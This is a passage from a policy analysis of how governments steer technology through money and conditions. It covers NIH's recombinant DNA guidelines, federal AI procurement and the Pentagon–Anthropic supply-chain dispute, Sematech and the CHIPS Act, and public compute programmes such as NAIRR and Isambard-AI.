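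A scientist who broke the guidelines could lose the grant. NIH took away some of Martin Cline's funding after Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval. From the end of 1978, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research also had to apply the guidelines to all such research done there, even if a company was paying for it. A committee at each university checked the work, so NIH did not have to employ a large number of inspectors.

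The guidelines set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on open benches |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that throws up a lot of droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry, safety cabinets, and low air pressure so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | A sealed area with airlocks, filtered air and a shower on the way out |

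They also set three levels of biological containment, based on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that lives poorly in the human gut. EK2 was a strain weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million should keep the inserted DNA going after an escape. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness had been confirmed in animal tests. Researchers could trade one kind of containment for the other. For most experiments with DNA from monkeys, apes or humans, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

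These rules slowed scientists and sometimes kept them from being first to a result. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to fly to a British germ-warfare laboratory for a P4 room where it could try to clone the human insulin gene. Genentech, founded two months before the guidelines came out, made human insulin first. Its collaborators built the gene from chemicals, a method that needed much less containment.

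### Why the rules loosened and companies followed them

The evidence soon suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not accidentally become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected.

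NIH responded by relaxing the guidelines in six revisions between December 1978 and August 1982, by which time most experiments were exempt. Fredrickson had chosen guidelines over formal regulations partly because they were easier to change, but the first revision still took two and a half years. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes his decision to release the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that federal law required. That decision was one cause of the delay, and NIH didn't complete the review until October 1977.

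Companies outside the grant system had no legal duty to follow any of this. In 1977 the interagency committee recommended a law to cover them, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, but none passed. Many companies still sent their plans to NIH for approval, and in 1980 NIH set up a formal procedure that protected their trade secrets.

Companies had good reasons to follow the guidelines. If a company had ignored them and caused an accident, it would have faced lawsuits and probably a much stricter law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a few other places had made the guidelines binding on everyone there. The companies' scientists came from universities and often still worked there. The conditions on public money also reached companies through patents. Stanford University held the basic patents on gene-splicing, which came out of publicly funded research, and NIH let it license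 them only to companies that promised to follow the containment rules. By the end of 1981, 73 companies had signed licenses. The rules also loosened every year, so compliance became cheaper as the industry grew.

The method worked less well when companies wanted to sell products and release altered organisms outdoors. In 1985 Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian company, injected trees on its roof with bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, without asking the government. The company was funded by investors and had no NIH grant to lose, so the EPA fined it under pesticide law instead. In June 1986 the White House divided responsibility for biotechnology products among agencies that already had legal powers over food, drugs, pesticides and crops.

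This case shows that a funder can get a whole field to change how it works within months, and can revise the rules repeatedly as evidence comes in. The case is not evidence that grant conditions can contain a serious danger. Scientists themselves had asked for the rules, and the feared harm never appeared, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have held. Critics also complained that NIH was policing research it existed to promote.

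### From a buyer's preference to a mandate

Executive Order 14409 made early government access to frontier models voluntary. Tillipman (2026) argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal purchasing can make that access compulsory in practice, and describes three ways this could happen.

The most formal condition is a purchasing statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It doesn't regulate private sales, but vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to keep a separate line for the government. Other large customers also began asking for the same accessibility paperwork.

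The President can also act without Congress by issuing an order. The White House budget office turns the order into purchasing guidance, which agencies write into contracts. A July 2025 order against "woke AI" followed this process. The Department of Energy now treats compliance with the resulting "unbiased AI principles" as a condition of winning a contract and getting paid, and a supplier that doesn't comply can lose the contract.

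The least visible way to set conditions is through the terms of individual contracts. An official buying a model can refuse bids from developers that haven't given the government early access, or score them lower. Tillipman thinks the lower score is often more powerful at first, because companies start to comply before anyone has announced a requirement.

These conditions can reach companies that never deal with the government. Suppose an agency hires a consulting firm that uses a software company's application, which runs on a developer's model. The Energy Department's clause binds subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, the consulting firm must certify that it met the contract's terms, and under the False Claims Act a false certification can cost it three times the government's loss. The firm therefore has a strong reason to demand the same promises from the software company,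 which will demand them from the developer.

NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of June 2026, applies this pressure more bluntly. According to Tillipman, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose pattern of conduct is inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. This test is much looser than breach of a contract term, and it lets officials punish a company for what it does outside the contract.

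### FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

Two older programmes followed the path that Tillipman predicts for AI. FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services, started in 2011 as guidance from the budget office. Cloud companies soon needed FedRAMP approval to sell to federal agencies, and Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on how to handle sensitive but unclassified information. At first, defence contractors mostly vouched for their own security, and many overstated it. CMMC requires outside assessors for much of the more sensitive work, and the Pentagon began adding it to contracts in November 2025.

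Tillipman uses these programmes to show that voluntary frameworks become binding, but the change can be slow. FedRAMP took 11 years to go from guidance to statute, and CMMC took 15 to go from the executive order into contracts, partly because contractors lobbied to narrow it. But in 2015, before FedRAMP became law, a company that wanted federal cloud business already could not treat it as optional.

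Unlike FedRAMP's requirements, which companies could read and prepare for, the benchmark that decides which AI models count as "covered" is classified. This is worrying because, if agencies start to favour developers that have been through the review, a losing bidder can challenge the scoring of its bid but may never see the standard behind it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important test of federal buying power so far was an attempt to loosen a developer's restrictions. Anthropic's contracts with the military barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

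The Pentagon argued that law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, so a supplier didn't need to add its own limits. It also feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with the technology (Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026)). Anthropic refused the term. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands (Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*).

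On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it (Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026)). Both men made these announcements on social media without citing any legal authority. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

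| Measure | Law behind it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | None cited | Blocked in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None cited | Blocked in August |
| First designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Struck down in August |
| Second designation | A 2018 supply chain security law, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

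In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March. She found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising its contracting position in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August she struck down the designation and blocked the two wider bans.

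On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the second designation, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

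For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but the government can't ban Anthropic everywhere or forbid contractors to deal with it. This seems close to the right line. A military that thinks a supplier's terms could endanger an operation should be free to buy from someone else, which requires only treasure. Telling thousands of other companies whom they may do business with is an exercise of authority and needs a law behind it. The Pentagon's decision to declare an American company a national security risk is harder to defend, because it could have ended the contract over the disputed terms without doing so, and the government had normally used that classification for foreign adversaries.

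### How much leverage does the money give?

Federal AI spending is small compared with the revenue of the leading developers. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that between September 2023 and March 2026, agencies committed $7.2 billion under new contracts that mention AI, or about $720 million a quarter. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If all of the federal money for an average quarter had gone to Anthropic, it would have equaled about 4% of that revenue.

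The Pentagon's own agreements were smaller still. Those it signed with four leading AI companies in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Anthropic now earns that much revenue in a little over a day. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered civilian agencies their chatbots for $1.

These figures could understate the leverage. Denford and colleagues' count misses contracts that pay for AI without mentioning it, and spending is rising fast. The same contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, almost all of it from the Pentagon. If agencies spent all of that on a single developer over five years, the developer would receive about $18 billion a year, equal to 27% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But many suppliers will share the money, and agencies often spend far less than a contract's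 ceiling.

So the government's payments to developers can't explain much of their compliance, and its payments to other companies explain more. Federal agencies committed about $793 billion to all contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). That is nearly twelve times Anthropic's annual revenue at the same rate, and the recipients include many companies that buy from AI developers, sell them computing power or invest in them. Figma, which makes design software, warned investors in May that the label on Anthropic could hurt its own federal sales because it had built AI features for agencies on Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)).

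Anthropic claims the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It is suing, so it has an interest in a high figure. But if the true loss is anywhere near that, almost all of it must have come from customers other than the Pentagon, whose agreement was worth at most $200 million. The company also warned in its share prospectus that disputes with the government could deter commercial customers, partners, staff and investors, whatever their outcome (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

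Developers also know that the government has other powers, as the June export order showed. Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence of the limits of this leverage, because the government used about as much buying power as it could and still did not get the contract term it wanted. By contrast, a university biologist who lost NIH funding in 1976 would probably have had to close the laboratory.

### Speed, secrecy and appeals

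A government can act quickly when it uses its buying power to stop buying. Hegseth went from a new contract policy to a designation in about two months, and a company has few ways to respond at that speed. Anthropic said in its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic (2026)) that it received the formal determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March. By then the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. That deadline passed at the start of September, three weeks before the court ruled. The only review inside the government was by the department that had issued the designation, which upheld it in June. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that Anthropic complained of late notice that time too.

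Writing good conditions is much slower. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. Agencies can save time by using an existing contract, but then they must accept its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this for an AI planning tool and found that it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award. The Pentagon's $200 million agreements avoid most normal purchasing rules, which makes them quicker to sign but harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

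The government can also use its buying power for almost any purpose. It can require politically neutral answers in the same way that it requires a safety test, and since 2025 it has used contract terms against its suppliers' diversity programmes. An elected government may reasonably care how its suppliers behave, but a company that accepts safety conditions from one administration has no assurance that the next will not use contracts to demand the opposite, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon asked it to drop limits it had written for safety reasons.

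The NIH guidelines worked well for a decade at changing what firms did. Laboratories built containment rooms, postponed experiments and switched to weakened bacteria. Federal AI purchasing has changed contract terms at some companies, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made a frontier model safer.

Officials also learned more from the guidelines than they do from AI contracts. Researchers had to describe risky experiments before starting them, and NIH had scientists who could understand the descriptions and use them to revise the rules. A federal agency that buys an AI model can ask for test results and audit rights, but all five agencies in GAO's review struggled to find experts who could use them. None of the four agencies that GAO checked for record-keeping was systematically recording what it learned from its AI purchases, so one agency can repeat a mistake that another has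 already made.

NIH kept pace with gene-splicing research better with each revision of its rules, because a standing committee met regularly and could recommend changes. Federal buyers of AI have no equivalent committee. Officials can change the terms of the next contract whenever they like, but signed contracts usually stay the same until someone renegotiates them, and a model may go through several versions in that time.

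## Subsidies to chipmakers: Sematech and the CHIPS Act

Federal contracts are worth too little to AI developers to explain much of what those developers do. Government money matters more to chipmakers, because a new factory can cost over $10 billion and Asian governments have helped pay for theirs for decades. The United States has twice used treasure to get chipmakers to do more at home. It began subsidizing their joint research in 1988 and their factories in 2022.

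### Sematech

American chipmakers founded a research consortium called Sematech in August 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken them in world sales. It soon had fourteen members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how it was funded and staffed. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, added about $100 million a year, just under half the budget. Members also lent Sematech more than half of its 400 technical staff, for six to 30 months each.

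At first Sematech planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, building and running a factory to demonstrate better ways of making chips. In 1989 it learned that its members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. It then shifted money towards helping those suppliers improve their machines. By 1991 about 48% of the budget was going to outside research, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that Sematech was handing cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

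In 1992 the Defense Department proposed ending Sematech's earmarked funding. Tech Monitor reported that ten of the twelve remaining members said they would not pay more to make up for it. Federal support continued until 1996, when Sematech and the government agreed to end it. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* points out that members then paid more than they had before. The consortium had changed by then and was starting to work with foreign companies, so this doesn't prove that the members had been bluffing, but it does show that a government can learn little by asking companies whether they need a subsidy.

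### Less duplication, or less private money?

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American companies, six of them Sematech members, between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes in each year, and each company's age and previous spending. Joining Sematech was associated with a fall of roughly 1.4 percentage points in this share. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the fall came to about $300 million a year.

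Companies tend to neglect research that would help their rivals as much as themselves. If Sematech had led its members to do more of this research, their total research spending should have risen. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly stopped duplicating one another's work. That is a gain, but companies that save money by sharing research have a good reason to do so without a subsidy.

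A less favorable explanation is that public money replaced private money. The government paid only $100 million a year, so dollar-for-dollar replacement could explain at most a third of the fall. But if the members would have set up a similar consortium without the subsidy, the whole subsidy was unnecessary.

Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the study. Two sets of published results were swapped, and 12 of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, the estimates became very imprecise and changed with the method. They also showed that sharing basic work can increase research. Suppose two companies each need $90 million of basic work and $30 million of their own development to earn $100 million from a new product. Neither will start alone, but if they split the basic work, each spends $75 million and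 both go ahead. Flamm and Wang think that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this can't settle whether the subsidy was justified.

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, and Sematech often gets some of the credit, but Irwin and Klenow give reasons for caution. The dollar had fallen sharply, a trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition, and demand was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors, which American companies were better at making. The industry's profits also began to recover in 1988, probably too early for Sematech's research to have had much effect. Sematech's clearest achievement was narrower. In 1992, GAO found it on schedule to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment.

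### Grants, tax credits and conditions

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping a chip factory. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025, but only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

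Any company that meets the credit's conditions can claim it, whereas the Commerce Department chooses who gets a grant. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), companies submitted 103 applications, and by July 2025 the department had funded 40 projects at 19 companies, with $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. The typical award covered 14.2% of a project's expected capital cost.

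A company pays for the work first, and the department reimburses it after checking that it has reached a milestone, such as installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. Each milestone has an expected date and a later due date, and the company loses the payment if it misses the due date. If the whole project misses a final deadline, the department can demand back money it has already paid.

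The department can also recover a grant if the company expands too much in China. For ten years, recipients may not increase the capacity of an advanced chip plant there by more than 5%, or of a plant for older chips by more than 10%. They may build new plants for older chips only if at least 85% of the output serves the Chinese market. Unlike the export rules, which cover sales, these limits apply to a company's own factories.

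By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the grants it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates but only about half by the expected dates, and another 125 were still in progress. The department can move the due dates, which makes them less strict. For example, it let one company finish two projects two years late so that the company could add a third elsewhere.

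The four largest recipients show how uneven progress has been.

| Company | Grants | Progress of the main plants |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Producing advanced chips in Arizona; Ohio plant delayed until at least 2030 |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | First Phoenix plant certified complete in June 2025; second delayed beyond its original 2026 start |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Opening of first New York plant moved from 2028 to late 2030 |
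| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Production in Taylor, Texas, moved from 2024 to 2025, then to 2026 |

Companies blamed shortages of skilled workers, weak demand and uncertainty about the subsidies. The department made its first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the Act passed.

### Paying for what would have happened anyway

A subsidy does not increase investment if the company would have built the same factory without it. Officials can't observe what the company would have done, and companies that would have built anyway have reason to hide it.

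Suppose the government gives ten factories costing $10 billion each the typical 14.2% grant, for a total of $14.2 billion. If none of the factories would have been built without the grants, the government pays 14 cents for each additional dollar of investment. If eight would have been built anyway, the grants produce only $20 billion of new investment, and the government pays 71 cents for each additional dollar. The tax credit makes the amount paid per additional dollar depend even more on how many factories would have been built anyway.

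| Share of investment that is additional | Public cost per additional dollar, grant only | With the 35% tax credit as well |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0.14 | $0.49 |
| Half | $0.28 | $0.98 |
| One-fifth | $0.71 | $2.46 |

Officials tried to estimate how much profit each company needed before it would invest. For most large grants they also negotiated "upside sharing", under which the company pays the government part of any profit above a set threshold. This was mainly meant to get honest forecasts. For example, a company might expect a profit of $10 billion but forecast $6 billion to get a larger grant. With the median threshold of $7.7 billion and the median share of 22%, it would later owe 22% of $2.3 billion, or about $500 million, so it would gain from the lie only if its grant rose by more than that. But a company could still understate its profits by a billion dollars or so and owe nothing,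 because officials set the thresholds well above the forecasts.

TSMC may have built its first Phoenix plant partly because it expected a federal grant. Construction started before the Act passed, which makes the plant's $2.9 billion award look wasted, but Congress had authorised such grants, without funding them, at the start of 2021. The Congressional Research Service cites research that found chipmakers were hiring in anticipation of federal money by June 2021. GlobalFoundries reportedly held back its construction plans until the Act passed, which could mean that it needed the money or that it was bargaining.

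Job estimates offer some indirect evidence on whether the subsidies changed what companies did. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) estimates that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the core chip industry. Verhoogen argued in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies were therefore not just taking money for what they would have done anyway. The study compares counties with and without chip plants, which makes it less convincing about the cause, because a global chip shortage and then the AI boom also gave chipmakers reasons to hire in the counties with plants.

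*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Boston Fed study of the county around Phoenix, found large gains in construction jobs but no measurable net change in chip manufacturing jobs, because existing plants cut staff while new ones hired. Neither study establishes how many factories were built because of the Act. The Act's main aim was a secure supply of chips, which could justify a high cost per job.

### The government as Intel's shareholder

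In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's remaining grants into shares. The government agreed to release $8.9 billion and received 9.9% of the company. Of that money, $3.2 billion came from a separate programme to make chips for the military. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale.

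In return for the stake, the department dropped Intel's remaining milestones and agreed to count its six projects as complete once the company had spent as much on eligible costs as its grants were worth. Intel had already spent that much, so all six projects were officially complete, including the unfinished Ohio plant. By April 2026, the department had paid companies a total of $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel.

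A large shareholder can usually learn a lot about a company by putting someone on its board or questioning its managers privately. The government became one of Intel's largest owners but took no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel also no longer has to report progress on the abandoned milestones, and those reports were the government's best source of information about the factories it had paid for.

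GAO put the value of the government's stake in Intel at $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, a paper gain larger than all the factory grants the department had awarded combined. An ordinary grant would have given taxpayers none of this gain, which is a good argument for taking shares. But a higher share price isn't evidence that Intel has built factories it would otherwise have cancelled.

The profit also gives the government a reason to favour Intel. At that price, a 1% rise in Intel's shares was worth about $446 million to the government, more than twice the annual budget of the Commerce Department bureau that licenses chip exports. The department also awards grants to Intel's competitors. Nvidia, which needs export licences to sell advanced chips in China, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a month after the government did. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the administration had no part in the deal,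 and there is no evidence that it did. But companies in Nvidia's position now have a reason to wonder whether the government would treat them better if they helped Intel.

The department has since taken shares, or options to buy shares, in several smaller companies, including the magnet maker USA Rare Earth. Those stakes create the same conflict on a smaller scale.

### Can a subsidy buy safety?

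None of the six criteria that officials used to select CHIPS Act factories concerned the safety of the AI systems that would run on the chips. A future programme could, for example, require recipients to build in features that report a chip's location. But the largest grants went to manufacturers, and manufacturers such as TSMC make chips that their customers design, so Nvidia and other designers would have to agree.

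The government could also pay for safety research directly. Prizes work well when judges can check the answer. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. The finalists found 54 of them, or 86%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The results are impressive, but the teams won prizes for using AI to secure other software, not for making AI itself safe.

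The Inverse Scaling Prize, a privately funded contest in 2022, was closer to AI safety. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes. The contest produced useful tests cheaply, but when Google researchers tested a larger model, performance still declined steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks.

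Safety is harder to subsidize than a factory because it is harder to verify. An inspector can see whether a factory exists, but a model that passes every test may still be dangerous. The largest developers also have plenty of money and employ safety researchers already, so a grant could easily replace their own spending. The same grant would probably fund more additional research at a university, where money is scarcer.

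### Factories, information and changes of plan

The CHIPS Act has probably brought some factories to the United States that companies would otherwise have built elsewhere or later, though nobody has shown how many. In 2022 the country made none of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that runs AI. The Commerce Department expects the U.S. share to reach 20% by 2030, but that forecast depends on plants still under construction.

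The applications gave officials unusually good information about the industry's private plans, in detail that few other levers provide. Companies had to submit supply chain maps, identify their customers and forecast their profits. Officials checked these claims through site visits, interviews with customers and outside consultants. But companies had a stake in how officials read their applications, and the department learned little about companies that didn't apply.

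Factory subsidies are slow to redirect, since a plant takes two to five years to build and milestones in the original CHIPS Act awards run to 2033. Research money is easier to redirect. Sematech changed its priorities within about two years of opening, partly because its members ran it and Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to alter its programme.

The CHIPS Act's closest equivalent to Sematech, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, had 200 member companies and universities when the Commerce Department cancelled its $7.4 billion award in August 2025. The department said the body running the centre had been set up illegally. GAO estimates that the change led to at least two years of lost planning and $64 million in closing costs. By July 2026 the department had cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards and spent only about 5% of the $11 billion. It has since made smaller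 awards to individual companies, including up to $389 million for four companies to develop power chips, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

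## Public compute for researchers and start-ups

When a government helps pay for a chip factory, the chips still go to whoever can pay the most. University laboratories and small companies usually can't, so several governments also provide computing power directly. They hope that outside researchers will check large developers' claims about their models, that start-ups will compete with those developers, and that officials will learn how the technology works.

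### Machines, vouchers and donations

A state can own the computer. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It is the main part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Buying the machine took treasure, but the programme depends mostly on organisation, because someone has to keep the machine running, judge applications and help people who have never used a supercomputer.

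A state can instead use treasure to pay for time on a private company's cloud. Britain piloted this in July 2026, offering about 20 small companies up to £400,000 of cloud credits each (UK government's *Cloud access call*). Chinese cities have issued compute vouchers for years. Davies and Vipra (2024), in *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, found that the vouchers cut the cost for start-ups and researchers by 40% to 50%. Chinese start-ups have to pay the rest themselves, which discourages them from asking for more compute than they need.

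Companies can also donate capacity to a public programme. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), has linked researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft since January 2024 (Government Executive, 2026). The donated capacity relies on nodality, since the NSF is well placed to bring donors and researchers together but can't require anyone to donate.

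| Programme | Who supplies the computing | Size | Public money | Users and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Federal and university centres, over 25 private partners | About 3.77 exaFLOPS | $35 million over five years for operations | Researchers and teachers; about 900 teams so far |
| UK AIRR | State-funded machines at Bristol and Cambridge, some cloud credits | 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025, 420 planned by 2030 | Over £1 billion for the expansion | Researchers and companies; projects must be in the UK and benefit it |
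| EU AI factories | Public supercomputers | 19 sites; about 25,000 processors at the largest | Shared between the EU and member states | Free support for start-ups and small companies |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Private consortia | Up to seven sites, each with roughly 75,000 to 100,000 processors | €1 billion from the EU so far, at least matched by member states | Customers worldwide, with a share of time for public buyers |
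| California's CalCompute (planned) | Undecided | None yet | Depends on the legislature | Undecided |
| China's city vouchers | Cloud providers and data centres | No fixed amount | 40% to 50% of the user's bill in 2024 | Vary by city, often limited to local companies |

The British and American figures may not be comparable, because a machine's speed in exaFLOPS (quintillions of calculations a second) depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS works out to about 3.9 quadrillion calculations a second for each of its 5,448 chips, close to Nvidia's best advertised rate for 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit precision that developers have often used for training, the machine would score about a quarter as much. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Granted AI, gives the American figure without stating the precision.

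The NSF made NAIRR permanent in September 2026 by funding an operations centre. The centre's $35 million pays for coordination and support but not hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR still depends on machines that other programmes and companies provide. CalCompute is at an earlier stage. California's SB 53 gives a consortium until 1 January 2027 to submit a plan for it, and even the plan depends on the legislature providing money.

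The EU's gigafactories are closer to a voucher than to a state-owned computer, because private consortia will build and run them, and the EU and member states will promise in advance to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. For €3 billion of equipment, the EU could commit up to €510 million, and member states would have to at least match the EU's commitment.

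Bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories opened in July 2026 with a November deadline. The EU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). It then gave bidders for one of the two groups of sites until February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Companies rarely bid on a project worth billions weeks before the deadline, so the lack of early bids doesn't prove a lack of interest. In November, five companies including Nokia and Telia announced a joint bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The first sites will probably not open before the second half of 2028.

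### More applicants than machine time

Public programmes usually measure awards in GPU hours (one AI chip working for one hour). A British first-time user can get up to 10,000 GPU hours, and a start-up backed by the government's Sovereign AI unit can get up to a million. At $2 an hour, a million would cost about $2 million.

In three months, Sovereign AI received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours (Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)). Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if all 5,448 of its chips ran continuously (5,448 × 8,760 hours). The start-ups had therefore asked for nearly 17 months of the entire machine, which also has to serve universities and the government's own testers. They probably asked for more than they would have paid for, because the compute is free, but there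 is clearly a shortage.

A 2026 call for larger scientific projects offered 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and officials could then use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones (UK government's *AI open access call*). This method is quick and fairly hard to rig, but it is better suited to supporting good science in general than to getting a specific question answered.

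### Next to a private data centre

LineShine in China, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking, draws about 42.2 megawatts (TOP500). The largest AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*), or about 25 times as much. The gap is even wider for AI work, because LineShine appears to use only general-purpose processors, which do far fewer AI calculations with the same electricity.

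The gap in AI chips is also large. Europe's most powerful AI factory has 25,000 high-performance processors (Agence Europe), while all of OpenAI's data centres together have the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (Epoch AI). If each European processor is roughly equivalent to one H100, OpenAI has about 68 times as much computing power as that factory. All seven gigafactories together, at full size, would have less than half of OpenAI's current computing power.

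Public machines could still train a large model if officials dedicated them to it. A training run at California's 10^26 threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half of uninterrupted use, and the European machine roughly four months. In practice, officials divide the time among many users. The largest award in the British call, 1.4 million GPU hours, is 2% of what such a run needs.

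### The supercomputer centres of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, American companies built the world's fastest computers, but few American academics could use one. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, had to go to Munich to work on an American-made Cray. The NSF first bought time on existing machines, much as a voucher scheme would. In 1985 and 1986 it set up five centres of its own, at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. It planned to spend about $200 million on the first four over five years. Thousands of researchers soon had access to the kind of machine that had mostly served weapons laboratories and large companies.

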